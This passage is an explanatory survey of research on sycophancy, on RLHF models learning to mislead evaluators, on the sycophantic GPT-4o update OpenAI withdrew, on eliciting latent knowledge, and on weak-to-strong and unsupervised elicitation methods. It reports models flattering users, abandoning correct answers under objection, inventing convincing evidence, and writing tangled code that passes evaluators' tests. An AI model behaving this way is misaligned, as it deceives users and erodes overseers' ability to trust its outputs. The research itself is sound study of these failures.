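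This may be why optimisation had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used best-of-N sampling with the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured declined. During reinforcement learning, two forms increased: praising work more when the user liked it, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training contributed too. The reward model also learned partly from AI judgements, but only for harmlessness.

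The researchers then tested 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they wrote a plain correction, had a model write a correction with an explanation, and selected a highly persuasive sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts. The reward model scored the sycophantic answer above the plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer above the explained correction 45% of the time. Crowd workers who couldn't look anything up also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was hard. Flattery alone can't explain their choices, because they did not necessarily hold the false belief themselves. In some cases they probably couldn't tell which answer was true.

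Newer results from Shapira and colleagues support parts of this account. They took questions in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the model's, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models trained on human comparisons gave the agreeing replies a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. Preference labels therefore seem to favor correction on most prompts, but agreement on a large minority.

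The 30% to 40% figure is rough. The researchers produced the two kinds of reply with different instructions and did not control for length or warmth, so the reward models may partly have rewarded an encouraging style. Some prompts also fit the definition of sycophancy badly, such as a question about the model's favourite colour that suggests "blue" as the answer.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models, saved at different stages of training. The habit of abandoning an answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but appeared in every version with later training. Those later versions range from supervised fine-tuning to final release, which suggests that preference labels are not the only cause. Demonstrations may also pass on the habit, especially if an older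 assistant wrote them. For example, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that GPT-4o supplied some of the fine-tuning responses for the open Tulu 3 models.

When the user objected and named a different answer, most of the later versions abandoned their high-confidence answers as often as their low-confidence ones. This is another reason to doubt that high confidence keeps a model from giving in to a user's objection.

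Comparing these studies requires some care because researchers measure sycophancy in different ways. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main definitions and points out that researchers have not checked whether people perceive the measured behaviour as sycophantic. Changing an answer after an objection can be reasonable if the user might know better, whereas praising a bad poem because the user wrote it is harder to defend.

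### More convincing without being more correct

Labellers can also reward a wrong answer because they don't notice the mistake. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes such mistakes harder to notice. The researchers trained small language models on two tasks. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program to solve a problem.

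Evaluators then judged whether the outputs were correct, without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after RLHF. The 35 evaluators of the reading task had three minutes per question, and the 10 student programmers had ten minutes per program. The researchers compared the evaluators' judgments with answers from people who had no time limit, or with a full set of program tests. Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments, but approval rose in all three.

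| Source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: people's verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: general preference labels from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

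In the first experiment, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they weren't trying less hard. Most evaluators also got worse, so a few gullible people can't account for the averages.

The outputs suggest how this happened. After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the few simple tests evaluators tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

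The three experiments differ in how directly they bear on preference labels. Only the Chatbot Arena reward came from people choosing between two answers. The programming reward came from an automatic check, which the researchers chose because it resembled evaluators' habits. The check's results had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

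Three minutes is also very little time for such a long passage, and evaluators were wrong about 40% of the time even before RLHF. The researchers answer that much of the feedback companies collect comes from anonymous users who may spend a minute on it. They did not test longer limits or more expert evaluators, so the experiments don't show how much either would help. The models had about 7 billion parameters and came out in 2023. Stronger models make fewer mistakes but may defend the remaining ones better, so the effect could be smaller or larger in current systems.

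### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that the company rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

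User ratings influenced both the training and the decision to release. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company says user feedback can favour agreeable answers, but it still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

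Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the model because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The users' approval was poor evidence that the new reward was safe, since a model trained to please users is likely to do well in a trial that measures whether they are pleased.

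OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the same update, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company afterwards added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. Its explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no results comparing training with and without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

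With thumbs ratings, unlike most preference labels, the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes models more sycophantic, because people who hold a false belief will favour answers that agree with it. If so, the company with the chat assistant could reduce the problem by sending conversations to independent labellers, provided its users consent. But independent labellers may also share a common misconception. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture by training two models that differ only in who judged the answers.

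### A proposal to audit labellers' states

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for a different bias, caused by the state labellers are in while they work. They suggest that sustained strain, for example from hours of reading about abuse or self-harm, may lead labellers to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. Fixed traits such as political beliefs would not explain this bias, because the same person would choose differently on a different day.

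Their calculation shows why a small shift could matter. Suppose 20% of labels come from labellers under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. This raises the comforting answer's overall share of choices from 50% to 53%, and the reward gap between the two answers from 0 to 0.12. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a model that initially gave each answer half the time would give the comforting one 77% of the time.

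Hiring more people in the same conditions would not remove the shift. It might not even help measure the shift much more precisely, because labellers who share a workplace may shift together. If 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent people.

All these numbers are illustrative, and the paper reports no experiment. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and it is unclear how often people who compare answers work in similar conditions. The paper makes five predictions, including that labellers' preference for comforting answers grows with their exposure to distressing material. Testing this prediction would require companies' private records of who labelled what and when.

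They have also planned a pilot study that would compare three versions of a Tulu 3 model on 200 prompts, to check whether their measures of comforting language are reliable and whether such language is more common in replies to distressed users. The pilot could not show that labellers' states were the cause, so they suggest controlled studies of how people label under neutral and stressful conditions. These would need ethical review because the material could harm the participants.

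## Training a model on labels from a less capable supervisor

Labellers in the RLHF experiments often approved wrong answers because they couldn't find the mistakes in the time they had. When a model is much better than people at a task, more time may not help. Researchers call a source of labels a weak supervisor if it is less capable at a task than the model trained on its labels. The model may learn to give the supervisor's answer even when it could have given a better one.

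### Predicting the labeller or reporting the truth

Suppose the company builds its filter from a large language model that saw thousands of reports of bank fraud in pretraining. The model can recognise politely worded fraud that the labellers mistake for harmless messages. Training still pushes the model towards the labellers' answer, because the loss measures only agreement with the labels. What the model learned about fraud may even help it predict the labels more accurately, if it can tell which frauds fool people.

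*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the security camera will show. The plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge each one by its predicted video. A plan in which a thief swaps the diamond for a fake would look fine to them. But the predictor probably represents the swap in its internal state, because it needs that information to predict the video.

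To extract this information, the developer adds a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor and trains it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People watch the videos and supply the labels. Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into an answer. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

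| What happens | Labeller's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no | no | no |
| A thief swaps it for a convincing fake | yes | no | yes |

Any mistaken label like the one for the swap favours the human simulator. If the developer leaves out every case that might fool a labeller, the two reporters fit the labels equally well, just as the filter that detects harm and the filter that detects insults both fit theirs.

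One possible remedy is to have a person run the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who checks only three of the others would miss the trick, so a reporter that imitates the observer would get the label wrong. But a reporter could also imitate a thorough person who checks all 100. That reporter would match every label and still fail on a trick that no person could think of.

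Another idea is to reward reporters during training for answers that vary more with the predictor's internal state. This is meant to favor the direct translator, whose answer depends on what really happened, over the human simulator, which gives the same answer whenever the plan and video look the same to a person. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. If a person would be 90% sure that the diamond is there, a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and answer "no" 10% of the time, so that its answers vary without depending on whether the diamond is there.

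These arguments show that a training method could fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they worry that a method that works on today's models could suddenly stop working on more capable ones. They also assume, for simplicity, that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayesian network. In practice, training might produce the direct translator because translating is easier than simulating a person, so whether a method fails is partly an experimental question.

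### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a version of the problem that researchers can measure, with a small model in place of the human labeller. They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had used roughly ten million times as much computation as the smallest. For each task, they took three steps:

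1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels. This was the weak supervisor, and its predictions on new examples became the weak labels.
2. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the ceiling that the student could hope to reach.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

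With a supervisor score of 60%, a student score of 75% and a ceiling of 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that copies its supervisor exactly has a PGR of zero.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Most successful change to the training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A loss that rewards confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
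| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models were closer in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than its supervisor: higher PGR, especially for large students |
| Preference labels for ChatGPT | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training first on the text of the answers without the preferences: 10 to 20 points higher |

Student models outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, although they were trained only to match the weak labels. The results were worst on preference labels, which are used to train the reward models in RLHF. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to models more capable than people, and they list the difference between the language and preference tasks as an open question. The "correct" labels in the preference task were also people's choices between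 answers, so even a PGR of 100% would only mean that the student predicted those choices well, including any preference for flattery.

The students copied many of their supervisors' mistakes. Suppose a supervisor labels 60 of 100 messages correctly, and the student is right on 55 of those 60 and on 20 of the other 40. The student scores 75%, but it agrees with its supervisor on 75 messages, because it matches 55 correct labels and repeats 20 mistakes. A perfect student would agree on only 60. Burns and colleagues found this pattern in all three tasks, with agreement often well above the supervisor's accuracy. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to learn them.

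Longer training made the copying worse. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on that task and 15 on the language datasets, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

A student can also represent the right answer better than its outputs suggest. On some of the language datasets, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the pretrained model's internal activity, and it was 72% accurate. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, which was noticeably better than the student's own answers and close to the 82% from fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels therefore made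 the correct concept easier to find inside the model, even where the student still gave its supervisor's wrong answers.

### The confidence loss

The large gain on the language datasets came from mixing the student's own predictions into the labels. For each example, the program rounds the student's prediction to 0 or 1 and trains the student towards

(1 − α) × weak label + α × rounded prediction

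where α reached 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the supervisor gives a message a 0.3 probability of being harmful and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the student's prediction is rounded to 1 and the training value is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer. The program raises α from zero over the first fifth of training, which gives the weak labels time to show the student what the task is.

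This is a form of self-training, so it can also reinforce the student's own confident mistakes (confirmation bias). It did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students, which had less knowledge to preserve. The rounding also relied on each dataset being split evenly between the two labels, because the program set its threshold so that exactly half of every batch was rounded up. To do the same, the company with the filter would have to know roughly what share of its messages are harmful.

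### Why a student can beat its supervisor

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain the gain for a simple kind of student, such as a linear layer trained on top of a network whose parameters stay fixed. The supervisor's label is the correct value plus an error. The student can represent only some patterns, and training finds the pattern it can represent that lies closest to the labels. Split the supervisor's average squared error into R, the part the student can represent, and U, the part it can't. Then

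supervisor's error = R + U

student's error = R + A

where A is the error the student would still have after training on correct labels. The student inherits R in full and drops U, so it beats its supervisor whenever U is larger than A.

Suppose the filter's supervisor scores polite messages too low and makes other errors that depend on the time of day. If the student sees only the text, and the time of day is unrelated to the text, the time-of-day errors average out. But the student can detect politeness, so it also learns to score polite messages too low.

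A developer therefore can't judge how useful a supervisor is from its accuracy alone. In an example from Li and Cai, two supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one and 6 with the other. These figures arise, for instance, if A is 2 and the supervisor's error has two parts, 4 and 1. If the student can't represent the larger part, its error is 1 + 2 = 3. If it can't represent the smaller part, its error is 4 + 2 = 6, and it does worse than its supervisor.

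A large neural network can represent almost any error, so the order in which such a student learns patterns matters more. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small network trained on examples that contain easy clues, hard clues or both, with a supervisor that can use only the easy ones. For the filter, an easy clue might be a threatening word and a hard one a misspelt bank name in a link. The supervisor correctly marks messages with both clues as harmful, and the student learns from these messages that the misspelt name is also a sign of harm. It can then recognise a polite message with only the misspelt name as harmful, although the supervisor was guessing on such messages.

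Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, the student can reach almost no error on new examples while still disagreeing with many of its training labels. In their experiments, this advantage disappeared when they kept training the student until it fitted every label. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training for too long, and says the supervisor needs to generalise well and give probabilities that match how often it is right.

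In the theory of Oh and colleagues, the supervisor's mistakes are unusually easy to overcome because they are random. On examples with only hard clues, the supervisor is wrong half the time. If it instead labeled all polite fraud harmless, its mistakes would form a consistent pattern that the student could learn.

### Choosing between supervisors

A company with several weak supervisors, such as contractors, keyword rules and older models, may want to know which to trust. Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabelled data isn't always enough to tell. In their example, each message has three independent features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Supervisor 1 scores each message 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 scores it −2u + z − v. The student can represent u and z but not v. The correct score is either u/2 + v or its negative, −u/2 − v. The table gives the average squared errors.

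| Correct score | Supervisor 1 | Student of supervisor 1 | Supervisor 2 | Student of supervisor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 |

The messages, both supervisors' scores and both students are identical in the two rows, but the better supervisor in one row is the worse one in the other. The company therefore can't tell which supervisor is better without a correct label. Comparing the supervisors reveals where they differ, but not an error they share. The Dawid–Skene algorithm avoids this problem only by assuming that mistakes are independent.

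In this example, one correct label would show which of the two possible scores is right, because they have opposite signs for every message. If correct labels contain some random error, the company needs more of them. Li and Cai show that, in general, the number of correct labels needed depends on how many differences between supervisors remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. The number of unresolved differences is at most one fewer than the number of supervisors. With five supervisors, the company would have to estimate at most four quantities, even if each message's embedding had thousands of numbers.

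Not knowing can also add little error. If the company averaged the two supervisors' scores, the student's error would be 2.25 in either row, compared with 2.00 for the best weighting. These results cover squared error and students that respond linearly to their labels, so they don't directly apply to fine-tuning a whole language model.

### Deciding when to trust a weak label

Several newer methods use some correct labels to judge the weak ones. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) use other datasets with known answers to train the student to predict the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If this probability is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. For example, the predicted probability was 99.6% for whether "cancer" is the disease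 that results from unregulated cell division, but only 13.4% for whether "acid snow" forms when certain gases dissolve in rain.

They tested the method with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as the supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. The table shows the PGR on three sets of questions.

| Training method | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) |
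|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.0% | 3.9% | 21.4% |
| Confidence loss | 61.0% | −10.8% | 27.5% |
| Selective method | 64.8% | 14.9% | 35.2% |

The negative figure means the confidence loss left the student less accurate than its supervisor. The selective method's PGR was between 41% and 71% with a better supervisor, a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. In all six comparisons, the selective method was the best of those tested, but on two of the three tasks it still recovered less than half the gap.

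In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether its answer is correct. They then keep only the labels that the network scores as most likely to be correct. In one experiment, they trained the network on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test with known answers, and used it to filter labels for five other multiple-choice tests. When the supervisor was a small Qwen model with an average accuracy of 52.6%, about 98% of the labels that passed the filter were correct.

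The effect on students varied. A 13-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% after training on trusted ones and 81.2% after training on correct ones. In eight such comparisons, students trained on trusted labels did significantly better than those trained on correct labels in one, and statistically the same in five. The filter helped less on mathematics, where an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 18.9% to 26.0% with random weak labels, 26.6% with trusted ones and 27.4% with correct ones.

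These results also show a weakness in PGR. The OLMo student's supervisor scored 43.1%, so training on random weak labels gives a PGR of 83%, but the student would have had a PGR of 81% without any training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure recovery from the untrained student's score instead of the supervisor's, which gives 12% for random weak labels and 96% for trusted ones. The same concern applies to the original chess results, where some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

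Other methods use agreement to judge which labels are reliable. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) labels individual steps of reasoning about gene experiments, which are expensive for experts to check. Several automatic judges mark each step as correct or incorrect. The method then measures how much the judges agree on that step and on the 20 most similar steps, and training can leave out labels that look unreliable. The paper reports competitive results with fewer labelled steps. However, the judges may make the same mistakes, because three of the judgements come from prompting one language model with different background information.

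The methods that learn when to trust a label need correct labels from a similar task. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that their filter worked on new tests with the same kind of answer but became less reliable when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. A company could train such a filter on frauds that banks have confirmed and use it on other messages, but the company would have no direct evidence that the filter works on frauds nobody has detected. Unsupervised elicitation avoids the supervisor's mistakes by not using the supervisor's labels.

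### Whether the results apply to human supervisors

The main reason for caution is that people's mistakes may be easier to copy than a small model's. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they are good at predicting what people would say, including the mistakes they would make. Pretraining gives them no similar practice at predicting GPT-2's mistakes. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. Their initial experiments with artificial mistakes support this concern. Students did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate, although the confidence loss could help even when the errors were easy to imitate.

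The test tasks also had answers that people already knew. Questions much like those in the science dataset probably appear in the pretraining text, so the student may have needed only a hint to recall the answers. Knowledge that a model discovered itself, and that no person had written down, might be harder to elicit. To partly address this concern, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise an image model pretrained without labels, and the student still did much better than AlexNet. This shows that a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining, but people can still easily check what is in a photograph.

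Burns and colleagues checked their students against correct labels many times while developing their methods, although they kept GPT-4 and about half the language datasets aside until the end. If no person could judge the task, a developer couldn't calculate the PGR or tell if the confidence loss had made the student worse. Burns and colleagues also measured only the accuracy of their reward models. They didn't train a language model against one, which could have led it to exploit the reward model's remaining mistakes.

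One proposed way to test how much the difference between human and machine mistakes matters is to have children of about eight or nine label data for a strong model. The labels would then contain human mistakes, and adults could still check the model's answers.

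## Replacing human labels with a model's own judgements

When labellers can't judge answers reliably, a developer can let a model write the labels. People then describe what they want instead of judging thousands of answers themselves, and the outcome depends on whether the model applies that description as they meant it.

### Labels from written principles

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, made labels from models, known as AI feedback, a standard part of training. The developer writes a list of principles, such as that the less harmful answer is better. The model answers a provocative question, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model reads pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. The developer trains a reward model on these choices, and training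 continues as in RLHF. Anthropic used AI feedback only for harmlessness and kept human preference labels for helpfulness.

The company with the message filter could write "A message is harmful if it tries to get money by deception" and have a model apply the sentence to all 10,000 messages. People would then make one judgement, in writing the sentence, instead of 10,000 small ones. A sentence is easier to inspect and change than thousands of labels, but a gap in it affects every message of the same kind. This one doesn't cover threats, so the model might mark them all harmless. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that people must also check whether the model interprets a principle as its writers intended.

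Labels from a chat model still depend on human labellers, because developers trained the chat model on human judgements. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the more helpful and harmless of two answers, then trained a Llama model on its choices. The Llama model agreed with the majority vote of four people on 65.2% of test pairs, and a model trained on individual labellers' choices agreed on 65.5%. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data behind GPT-4o may limit its judgement, though two similar scores can't establish that.

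### Contrast-consistent search

Unsupervised elicitation tries to avoid this dependence by starting from a pretrained model with no later training. In Wen and colleagues' tests, asking such a model directly was often no more accurate than guessing, even with a carefully designed prompt. The methods therefore look for labels that are consistent with one another.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and three co-authors introduced in 2022, looks for consistency in the model's internal activity. For the claim "This message is harmful", the program adds "yes" to one copy and "no" to another, and records the activity at the last token of each. It subtracts the average for all the "yes" copies and the average for all the "no" copies, so that the added word itself gives less away. It then trains a probe, a small linear classifier, to turn the activity into a probability that the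 copy is true. If the two probabilities are p₊ and p₋, the loss is

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A probe that always outputs 0.5 is consistent, but its loss is 0.25.

Other properties besides truth can flip between the two copies, and Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that CCS can instead detect whether a character mentioned in the prompt would agree with the claim. The loss also stays the same if the probe swaps "true" and "false", so somebody has to decide which output means "true".

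### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen and colleagues' method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a whole set of labels that fit together. Its main measure is mutual predictability. For each example, the program shows the pretrained model all the other examples with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to this example's label. It then adds up the logarithms:

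P(D) = Σ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples)

The sum is high if the labels seem to follow one concept that the model knows. Labelling everything "true" is also highly predictable, so the program counts contradictions, I(D), using simple rules. For example, A can't be more harmful than B if B is more harmful than A. The score is

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

where α usually starts at 50. Suppose the company asks about four claims:

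1. "Dinner at eight?" is more harmful than "Send me your PIN".
2. "Send me your PIN" is more harmful than "Dinner at eight?".
3. "See you soon" is more harmful than "I'll break your legs".
4. "I'll break your legs" is more harmful than "See you soon".

The table uses invented probabilities.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | α·P(D) | Contradictions | Score |
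|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| All true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 2 | −12.3 |

The second row is as free of contradictions as the first, but it fits the model's idea of harm badly. The third row wins because two contradictions cost very little when α is 50. Wen and colleagues likewise found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly:

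1. The program gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, usually one with a logical connection to those already labelled. It may also return to an earlier example and correct it.
3. It gives this example the label that the model considers most probable in view of all the others. If this causes a contradiction, the program tries every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keeps the pair with the best score.
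4. It accepts the change if the score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it accepts the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks. A fall of 2 has an 82% chance of acceptance at the start and 21% after 1,000 rounds.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, then the developer fine-tunes the pretrained model on the finished labels.

Accepting some worse scores early on helps the search escape a poor start. When all eight initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. The repairs mattered most for comparing answers. Without them, the search almost always gave every claim in that task the same label.

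### Results with ICM

The table shows test accuracy after training on labels from different sources. The CCS figures are for the best layer of the network and the better of the two directions, and identifying these requires correct labels.

| Task | ICM | Correct labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
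| Telling true answers from common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (individual labellers' choices) | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not reported |

ICM did nearly as well as correct labels on the first two tasks. Wen and colleagues included the blog task because models are much better at it than people. Five freelancers judged about 60% of 100 test pairs correctly. Their labels on the training examples were 53.8% accurate, and the model did much worse when trained on those labels than on its own.

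One possible explanation is that models can do well on these tests despite some wrong labels. To check, the researchers randomly changed some correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models given these labels did substantially worse. ICM's mistakes probably do less harm because they are consistent with the model's existing judgements.

Wen and colleagues then trained a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. They used a modified version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on those labels, and trained the assistant against that reward model. They trained a second assistant against a reward model built on Anthropic's human labels. The two assistants had the same average score, but the unsupervised one scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from Claude 4 Opus's reward model, so they reflect another Anthropic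 model's ratings rather than human judgements.

The unsupervised reward model was less accurate than the human-trained model when both used 5,000 pairs. On two difficult sets of questions, the human-trained model was right 66% of the time, while most of the other models were close to guessing. But with only 512 human labels, the human-trained model was 6% less accurate on average than the unsupervised model trained on 5,000 pairs. A developer with few reliable labels therefore has more to gain from ICM than one with thousands.

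ICM did no better than guessing on a task designed to be impossible. The researchers pretended to like poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. As with clustering, nothing in the unlabelled poems indicated what the person wanted. Part of the company's definition of harm may also be impossible to infer from unlabelled data, for instance if it wants to block gambling adverts that most people would consider merely annoying.

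### Simpler methods and a failed reproduction

Much of ICM's success doesn't require its elaborate search. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested a simpler method, bootstrapping, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. Bootstrapping puts a model's predictions for some examples into the next round's prompt as worked examples. This is self-training without changing the parameters, so it carries the same risk of confirmation bias. When contradictory predictions were repaired, bootstrapping closed 83% to 100% of the gap between the unaided model and one prompted with correct labels. With fine-tuning, it closed 91% to 99%. Even random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93%, because the examples showed the model what kind of task it was doing.

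Matching correct labels on these tests is therefore a fairly low bar. Whether unsupervised methods matched them also depended on the amount of data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy with correct labels rose by roughly 10 percentage points. The unsupervised methods improved less, usually not at all, and the accuracy of some fell to between 50% and 55%. The researchers argue that a large set of correct labels teaches the model something new, while its own labels can only bring out what it has already learned. They didn't test ICM on the larger set.

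They also found a leak in the TruthfulQA test. The program's consistency rule used the correct labels to decide which answers to a question had to share a label. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and its wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The rule required these answers to be labelled all true or all false, so if the model correctly judged one to be wrong, the rule gave the correct label for the others. The near-match with correct labels on TruthfulQA is therefore weaker evidence than the one on GSM8K.

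Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce ICM's results with its published code. On Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled 256 examples. On the blog task, they peaked at about 65%. The original researchers confirmed that the settings were right, and one of them had earlier replicated the findings on another model with separate code. The fault may lie in the published code rather than the method, but a developer without correct labels to check against wouldn't have seen the accuracy fall.

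The original prompts also ended with a stray space, which may have lowered the unaided model's score. In the new tests, the unaided model scored about 75% on the blog task, compared with the 65% reported before, so ICM had less room to improve on it. ICM is slow because it rechecks every existing label whenever it considers a new one. Labelling 256 examples takes at least 256²/2, or about 33,000, runs of the model. This took hours on four powerful processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

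### Stress tests and easy-to-hard training

All these tests were favourable in other ways. The data contained about as many true claims as false ones, every claim could be judged true or false, and no other property was more prominent than the target one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested prompting and probing methods, including CCS, on Llama models. They didn't run ICM, but used bootstrapping as a stand-in that needs less compute.

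They also tested easy-to-hard training, in which a developer trains on an easy task with reliable labels and hopes the result carries over to a harder one. The easy task was to judge whether simple statements that one number is larger than another were true. If a probe learned to detect truth from these statements, it might also detect a wrong solution to a mathematics problem.

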